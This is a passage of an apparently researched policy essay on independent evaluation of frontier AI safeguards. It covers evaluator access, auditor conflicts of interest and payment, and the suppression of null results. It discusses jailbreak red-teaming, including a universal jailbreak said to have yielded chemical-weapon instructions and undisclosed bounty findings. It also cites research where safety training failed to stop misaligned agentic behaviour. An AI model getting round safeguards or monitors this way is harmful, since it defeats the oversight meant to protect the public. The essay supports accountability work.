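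OpenAI says that it gives assessors what each evaluation needs, and that its rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments. It consulted the assessors about these rules and published them partly to encourage debate, because the industry has no standard terms yet. It also says that only some investigations need long periods on site, and that more embedded work will follow this first phase.

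A team checking a set of tests doesn't need to read everyone's messages, which is a decent argument for giving Transluce less access than METR. OpenAI also has an obvious reason to be cautious about METR, which had put six people inside a direct competitor a month earlier. But Anthropic faced the same risk when it gave METR access, and dealt with it by excluding a few kinds of information and binding the team to secrecy. OpenAI's caution may be reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise of employee-level access.

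OpenAI presents the pilot as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. The accord doesn't specify how evaluators should work, so the pilot could satisfy it and still fall well short of what Altman promised in September.

### Secrets that evaluators need to keep

Evaluators have their own reasons to keep test questions confidential. A developer that can read the questions can train its model or its filter on them, deliberately or by accident. Questions written by a government can also reveal what it knows about making weapons or breaking into computers.

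MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google in which, according to William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum of Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. AISI might be more willing to use sensitive material on a company's model under such an arrangement. However, a developer who can't see the prompts can't easily check whether a bad result came from a weak safeguard or a badly designed test.

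Hiding prompts works best when evaluators work from outside, sending requests and reading the answers. Evaluators embedded at a company have more trouble keeping secrets from it. Those at OpenAI in the summer used the company's devices, and METR's team uses Anthropic's hardware, so either company could presumably see which files an evaluator had opened and guess what the evaluator suspected. Employees may also hesitate to report a problem to an evaluator if a colleague sits in on the conversation. The day before Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR's team, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

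Some of these terms, now negotiated privately, may eventually be set by law. From January 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. However, the developers will commission the audits themselves, and the summaries can leave out a great deal.

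## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Illinois will let developers commission their own audits, so a company that dislikes one auditor's findings could hire another next time. Companies choose and pay their auditors in many other industries too. This arrangement can bias results even if every auditor tells the truth.

### Bias without lies

Suppose five honest, competent firms test misuse filters, but their attackers differ in skill and they count successes differently. For the same filter, they would report that it stops 80%, 84%, 88%, 92% and 96% of attacks. A developer who knows their methods can hire the fifth firm and publish an honest result that is eight percentage points above the average. The firm with the toughest attackers loses business, and the others notice. After a few years, most of the surviving firms may use lenient methods, even though nobody asked for a favourable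 report.

A client may also buy other services from its auditor. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An auditor in this position could lose the consulting work as well as the audit if it reported a problem.

Individual staff can have similar conflicts. Many people qualified to test frontier models used to work at AI companies, and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope the company they are evaluating will hire them.

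Credit ratings show evidence of this kind of bias. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

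### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

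The researchers studied all 473 plants that had to use these private auditors in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover a proper audit.
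- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit.

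Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the evidence for this reduction comes from water pollution, since the effect on air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14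 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants faced the most risk from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The researchers can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The parts probably depend on one another. For example, a factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements.

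*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a policy report on the same trial, gives preliminary results for a separate change, in which inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment.

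### From chimneys to AI models

The Gujarat trial tested whether an auditing system worked. It had a comparison group, and the researchers measured both pollution and the accuracy of the audit reports. AI auditing doesn't seem to have had a comparable trial, so the case for copying any part of the Gujarat system depends on how similar the two settings are.

The same firms reported differently depending on who hired, paid and checked them, and this is the finding that applies most directly to AI. Picking evaluators with good reputations may therefore not be enough. Certification and rotation may not be enough either, since Gujarat already had both.

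Measurement is much harder in AI. Two technicians can measure emissions from the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the results with a legal limit. A second red team would try different attacks on a filter, so its result could differ even if the first team worked honestly. Repeat tests could still catch an evaluator who skipped attacks or left out bad results, as long as the developer had kept the version the evaluator tested.

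Random assignment also works best with many clients and auditors. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. AI has only a few frontier developers, and CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A random draw could also assign evaluators who know one developer's secrets to a rival.

The Gujarat regulator could punish factories as well. In the year before the trial, it had the water or electricity cut off at about 10% of the plants. Without that threat, an honest report would have given a factory little reason to clean up. A frontier developer can usually refuse an evaluator, and few public bodies other than the European Commission can order it to fix a weak safeguard.

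### How AI evaluators are paid now

METR relies on outside donors. It recently received commitments of about $71 million, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. It took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but personal ties can also influence judgement.

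Donors can also bias an evaluator. People who donate to an AI safety nonprofit probably worry about AI more than most, and might lose interest if the nonprofit kept finding that safeguards work. But they don't profit from a model's release, so any pressure from them is more likely to make an evaluator too critical than too lenient.

A developer can still influence an evaluator it doesn't pay. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

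Anthropic pays Accenture for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent and nobody has settled on a better system. In the long term, it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had proposed this in June, and that Accenture can work with other developers and Anthropic with other evaluators.

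Urgency is a reasonable defence of a temporary payment, but the companies also have other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group the previous December, with a dedicated practice built around Claude and with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore has a reason to want businesses to trust Claude, whoever pays Faculty, because a report that Claude's safeguards were weak could hurt Accenture's sales.

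Accenture doesn't appear to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a different test, under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well pass because it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, while a small evaluator might not survive losing its largest client. But Accenture could pass this test and still have a strong interest in the success of its joint business with Anthropic.

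OpenAI pays some outside assessors or gives them credits for using its models. Apart from METR, which isn't paid, it's unclear which groups in its November pilot receive either. Credits are valuable because testing a model thoroughly can use a lot of computing. Losing them would threaten an evaluator's survival less than losing a fee, but it would still hurt an evaluator whose research depends on free use of a model.

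Pooled funding wouldn't stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Like the developer choosing among the five firms, a developer that paid nothing could still pick the evaluator whose methods suit it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

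### A shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that AI companies pay into a shared assessment fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million for each top company, about what large American companies pay to have their accounts audited. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

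At those rates, five companies would provide about $50 million to $250 million a year. That would be a lot for evaluators as small as METR, but Anthropic and Accenture's plan alone implies that the two companies will spend at least $400 million a year between them. Some of that money may go to training and software instead of evaluations, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that a fund of this size could struggle to compete with direct contracts for skilled staff.

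The fund would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient assessor, as long as the companies didn't control the fund's choices. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. That might be the fastest way to start, but it would give the companies early influence over the rules. A company could also stop contributing after a harsh report unless a law required it to pay.

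### Licensed verifiers

Under another proposal, the government would license private groups, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI companies meet safety goals set by the government. The nonprofit Fathom has turned the proposal into model legislation. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

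Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a field with no shared definition of independence or conflict of interest. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always seem to lack impartiality, so an accreditor needs to oversee the auditors. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. Both would probably gain from a system that brought more business to qualified firms, but accreditation would also give clients information they lack.

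Developers would typically still choose and pay their licensed verifier. Weil compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop among agencies for a good rating. A lenient verifier becomes even more valuable to developers if certification also protects them in court.

The government could withdraw the licences of lenient verifiers, but Weil argues that it would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgements, and that a government with such expertise would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

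This objection is weaker if the government only has to check a sample. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings, but the new system still removed most of the false reports. AISI could repeat a few of the attacks a verifier ran on a filter. That would still take skilled people, but far fewer than testing every safeguard at every company.

### Random assignment

Duflo and colleagues recommended that Gujarat's regulator assign auditors at random every year, fix their pay and have outside experts recheck some of their work. With random assignment, companies can't choose a lenient auditor, so auditors can't win new clients by being lenient.

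For frontier AI, a public body could draw an evaluator from a shortlist that excludes those with conflicts of interest or without the right skills. A developer might be allowed to object for specific reasons, such as an evaluator's current work for a rival. But if only two or three groups can test internal monitoring, the draw offers little protection, because each group can expect to work with the same developers again and so has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

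### Paying auditors for what they don't miss

Neither a central fund nor a random draw gives auditors a reason to invest in better tests. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how governments could give them one. In the model, auditors choose between high-quality work, which costs them one unit, and low-quality work, which costs nothing and catches nobody. The government can't tell which kind an auditor does, but AI companies can, and some take safety precautions only if the auditor does high-quality work.

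Suppose, as an illustration, that the government has three units to offer an auditor for each company:

- If it pays every auditor, a good one keeps two units after costs and a bad one keeps three. Auditors have no reason to do good work.
- If it pays only for catching unsafe companies, a good auditor may scare companies into behaving safely. The auditor then catches nobody and loses one unit. Bova calls this kind of payment an "Adversarial Incentive".
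- If it pays unless it finds that the auditor missed something they should have caught, a good auditor who scares companies into behaving safely keeps two units. If the government discovers half of a bad auditor's failures, the bad auditor averages 1.5 units, so good work pays better.

Bova recommends the last of these, which he calls "Vigilant Incentives". In this example it works if the government discovers more than a third of the failures:

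3 × (1 − chance of discovery) < 2, so chance of discovery > 1/3

An auditor paid this way can report that a filter works without losing money, so it has no reason to exaggerate the filter's weaknesses. But the scheme has only been tested in a model, and it depends on the government finding failures on its own. If a weak monitor misses a misbehaving agent and nobody finds out, the auditor who approved the monitor still gets paid.

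It could also be hard to decide what an auditor should have caught. If a developer withheld the logs that would have revealed the problem, the auditor arguably shouldn't lose the payment, so each contract would need to record what the auditor was allowed to see. Bova warns that strong incentives for auditors could slow companies down unnecessarily if the risks turn out to be low.

### What the laws and the accord require

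The US rules and proposals mostly leave the choice of evaluator to the developer.

| | Status | Who selects | Who pays | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits required from January 2028 | Developer | Developer commissions the audit | Compliance |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Typically the developer, from licensed verifiers | Typically the developer | Whether the developer meets the verifier's standards |
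| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No assignment rule reported | No payment rule reported | Creates a registry of auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Company | Unsettled | Not specified |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Typically the developer, from licensed verifiers | Typically the developer | How the developer manages risk |

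Illinois requires only compliance audits, so an auditor could confirm that a company installed the filter it had promised and never test how many attacks the filter stops. MINT Research reports that AVERI, the auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage, endorsed the Illinois bill.

CNBC reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill establishing a framework for IVOs and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. These match SB 813 and AB 1405, although Weil wrote in July that SB 813 had failed that session. In the version he described, a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general would set standards, and developers who met them would gain protection from some lawsuits. It is unclear whether the signed law kept this protection. A registry could help developers and the public find qualified auditors, but wouldn't by itself prevent a developer from choosing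 the most lenient one.

Anthropic backed both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement, and one of its executives told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that the company supports the bill's IVO provision. The companies' support makes such laws easier to pass, but it is weaker evidence that the laws will lead to strict audits, since the companies would typically choose their own verifiers.

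Other states have gone less far. According to Weil, a Connecticut pilot lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

CNBC notes that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators mentioned in the White House accord, or whom they should report to. Anthropic can pay Accenture, work with METR without paying it, and count both as evaluators under the accord.

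The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. Weil describes their task as auditing developers' efforts to manage risk. That could include effectiveness tests, depending on the goals the government sets. An IVO can read and approve a monitoring plan if a goal only requires the developer to have one, but it has to stage attacks if the goal requires a monitor to catch a minimum share of them.

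## Whether failures and null results get reported

An honest, well-paid evaluator may attack a company's monitor for a month and find that it makes no detectable difference. That null result could lead other developers to retest similar monitors, and a regulator to stop accepting such a monitor as a reason to approve a release. But if the result is never published, people will hear mainly about the tests that went well and will trust untested measures too much.

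### Twenty successes in 28 reports

In an example with invented numbers, developers test 100 safety measures, of which 20 work. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect when the measure works (its power) and a 5% chance of showing an effect when the measure does nothing (its false positive rate).

| | Positive result | Null result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 measures that work | 16 | 4 |
| 80 measures that don't | 4 | 76 |
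| All 100 | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the testers publish every positive result but only one null result in ten. Readers then see 20 successes and 8 nulls:

20 / (20 + 8) ≈ 71%

Only 20% of the measures work. Of the 20 positive reports, 16 are right, but anyone who uses the published record to guess whether a new measure will work will expect success far too often.

Repeated testing makes this worse. If five teams independently test all 100 measures and publish only positive results, almost all of the 20 working measures will get at least one published success. About 18 of the 80 useless ones will too, because the chance of at least one false positive in five tests is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A reader would find published support for about 38 measures, only slightly more than half of which work. If all 500 results were published, the reader could sort most of the measures correctly, since a working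 one would typically pass four of its five tests and a useless one would usually pass none.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer that records a null result may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a 2024 warning from legal scholars that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". The same fear could stop a developer from running the test at all, leaving no result to find later. Reporting failures could also hurt a developer's reputation, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks.

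Companies have been accused of this kind of secrecy about other unwelcome research. In court filings described by Insurance Journal (2025), US school districts claim that Meta ended a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI became "more guarded" about publishing negative economic findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. Neither case involves a safety measure, and the Meta claims come from the company's opponents in court, although the filings quote internal documents.

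Governments have political and diplomatic reasons to withhold results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The government never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the government withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

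One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report was never published. NIST declined to comment, so the reason remains unconfirmed. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies was also "very difficult" under President Biden, so the problem probably isn't specific to one administration.

Diplomacy could be a bigger problem for Britain's AISI. AISI would take a risk by announcing that a named American company's filter does nothing, when the US government has already asked companies to withhold new models from it. Security rules could also keep a null result on a nuclear filter secret for years. AISI was candid about its own cyber-testing incident, but that disclosure mostly embarrassed AISI.

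METR criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research and later got better access, so a harsh review doesn't always stop an independent evaluator from being invited back. But evaluators can withhold unfavourable results without publishing anything false. One that tests ten companies' monitors and finds three useless could publish only the other seven results and perhaps keep all ten clients.

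Journals and conferences prefer positive findings, which discourages academics from reporting failures and null results. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes the "file drawer" of negative or null results that selective reporting leaves behind. Researchers can more easily publish a paper that breaks someone else's defence than one showing that their own made no difference, so academic publishing exposes other people's failures better than it records researchers' own.

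If an insurer learned from its claims that a control it requires doesn't reduce losses, it could drop the requirement and undercut its rivals, but that advantage would last only until they found out too.

### How other fields dealt with the file drawer

When psychologists repeated old experiments in a large 2015 project, only 36% of the repeats produced statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies, and the effects were about half as large. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) attributes the wider replication crisis largely to flexible, often undisclosed choices about how to collect, analyse and report data.

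One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Medicine did this first, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now has more than half a million entries. Readers can compare a published trial with its registered plan and see when a registered trial never reports its results.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the research plan before the experiment, and the journal provisionally agrees to publish the study whatever the result, according to the magazine of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The Center for Open Science quotes Chris Chambers, a psychologist who promotes the format, as saying that this changes authors' incentives from producing "the most beautiful story to the most accurate one".

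*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Even without the comparison, 96% is suspiciously high, because if every hypothesis in those papers had been true, tests with 80% power would have confirmed only about 80% of them. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format, and some may have chosen registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted. Scheel and colleagues think the gap is plausibly explained in part by less publication bias in registered reports, fewer false positives, or both.

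### Registration in AI safety

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Registered reports are hard to find anywhere in AI, according to AAAI's magazine, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, proposes linking a registry to a journal that would accept null results, ideally with a guarantee of publication.

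Gringras did register his own study. He ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that turns a model into an agent or splits its work into steps. Before starting, he decided that an average difference of less than two percentage points would not count as a meaningful change. Two scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 points each, which was within that margin, and the third lowered it by 7.3 points.

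A margin set in advance makes a null result much more useful. Without one, "we found no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small to detect even a large effect. Gringras had set a margin, and so could conclude that any average effect of those two scaffolds was probably small, although individual models sometimes changed a lot.

He also found that a cruder method of counting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A researcher who picks the scoring method after seeing the answers can therefore reach badly wrong conclusions without meaning to. But scaffolds aren't safety measures, so this was a study of how to measure safety. It's unclear whether anyone has preregistered a test of whether a frontier developer's safeguard works.

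Registration is also easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A researcher can test a filter with fifteen sets of prompts in an afternoon and then register the set on which it worked, whereas a drug company can't quietly run a trial ten times before registering it. To show how much the choice of prompts and other methods matters, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number in a question biases language models, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis. Depending on the combination, the models showed a strong bias, none, or a bias in the opposite direction.

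Vaccaro therefore proposes a registration form on which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. An outsider can't easily check these reports, but an evaluator embedded at a developer might be able to check them against the company's own logs, which should record the earlier runs.

Preregistration can also lengthen projects and add stress, as *Reproducibility* acknowledges. An evaluator with two weeks' notice before a model's release can't wait for journal reviewers, but it can file a dated list of planned tests and later account for each one. The registry could keep sensitive plans sealed and publish only how many tests an evaluator had started and how many it had reported.

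### A registered trial with a null result

One of the most careful registered studies related to AI safety tested whether chatbots help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

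The participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each person was in. The registered primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots either cutting the success rate by three quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

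The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore weak reassurance, and models have improved since the trial.

Other results gave some evidence of a modest benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with chatbots grew the cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The researchers reported this as a secondary result, but they could easily have put it in the headline if they hadn't registered a primary outcome. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they also combined the tasks and estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor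 of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This trial compared people using chatbots that had their safety classifiers switched off with people who had no AI, so it tested the hazard rather than the classifiers. Testing the classifiers would have required a third group using the same chatbots with the classifiers on. Even that might have revealed little, because the chatbots produced no clear increase in success even with the classifiers off.

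An advisory board also had to authorise publication, and two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had one representative on it. The result was fairly favourable to the Forum's member companies, so the board's approval is weak evidence of what it would have done if the study had found that chatbots helped a lot. That finding would also have been more dangerous to publish.

### Failures that did come out

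Some developers have published null results about their own safety methods. Anthropic reported that a training method devised by AI agents worked in small experiments but produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. Anthropic published this result in the same article as the agents' successes, some of which carried over to new maths and coding problems.

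In August 2026, Anthropic reported the more successful experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8. A reader who saw only that experiment might conclude that such methods usually still work when moved to a large model. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had tried over 50 solutions before finding the best one. Publishing the number of attempts takes almost no effort, and it lets readers allow for the luck involved in picking the best result.

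*Enmo Safety* (2026), a paper by the developers of an external safety layer for language models, also reports a null result. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved unsafely in 1.8% of attacks both with and without the final version of the layer. The test used only 25 items per benchmark, so it could have missed a real benefit.

Academics have published failures of their own methods, such as O'Brien and colleagues' training on false biology. They have also published failures of other people's methods, such as the tampering defences that Hossain and colleagues tested. Gringras cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training failed to prevent misaligned behaviour once a model moved from chatting to acting as an agent.

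Most of these null results concern experimental methods or models that anyone can download. Named commercial products appear in reports of successful jailbreaks, but a jailbreak shows only that someone can get past a safeguard, which may still stop most people. It's unclear whether any frontier developer has published a null result on a safeguard in a product it was selling at the time. That would be the hardest kind to admit, because customers would question whether they had been protected.

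### Publishing without helping attackers

Some failures are dangerous to publish because a detailed report can give attackers a working method before the company repairs the safeguard. Even saying only that a filter doesn't work might encourage attacks. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the international network of government institutes still listed what evaluators should share as an open question after a 2025 meeting.

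Canada's industry ministry, ISED, has since recommended being as open as possible by default. Developers may need every detail of an attack, trusted bodies such as governments can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get enough to understand the result without being able to copy the attack. Under this approach, a report can leave out dangerous details but should still disclose the failure.

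Cybersecurity researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, then published it. Since 1988, a coordination centre called CERT/CC has received reports, arranged repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards, so no company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

AI companies' bounty programmes are stricter. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings. Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety research programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that such terms do more to protect companies' reputations than the public. Both work for organisations with an interest in freer publication, but the ban on discussing fixed flaws is hard to justify on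 safety grounds alone. The risk that a fixed flaw could inspire a variant is a reason to withhold only the exact prompts.

Delaying disclosure works less well when there is no quick fix. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If so, a few months might be too short. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

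A summary can often be published sooner than the full report. For a filter, it could state how often the same attacks succeeded with and without the filter, how many hours the red team needed, and how long the repair took. An attacker couldn't rebuild the method from those figures. Null results should be especially easy to summarise, since there may be no clever attack to hide. The main risk is a vague summary that states only that testers found problems and the company fixed them.

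When results are too sensitive even for a summary, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to let researchers share them with governments and with other developers whose models have the same weakness. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks by a common standard, notify everyone affected, and later publish how many each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but the tool depends on companies agreeing to take part.

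Many companies have no process for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Britain's AISI and National Cyber Security Centre have said bounty programmes could help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

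Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 has looser terms than its biological programme. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because the US government had shut down access to the model days after its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak.

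A confidential report to a regulator at least reaches someone who might be able to act on it. But a government can also withhold a report, as the NIST exercise showed, and buyers of the product would learn nothing. The regulator would need to publish a summary by a fixed date that neither it nor the company could postpone indefinitely.
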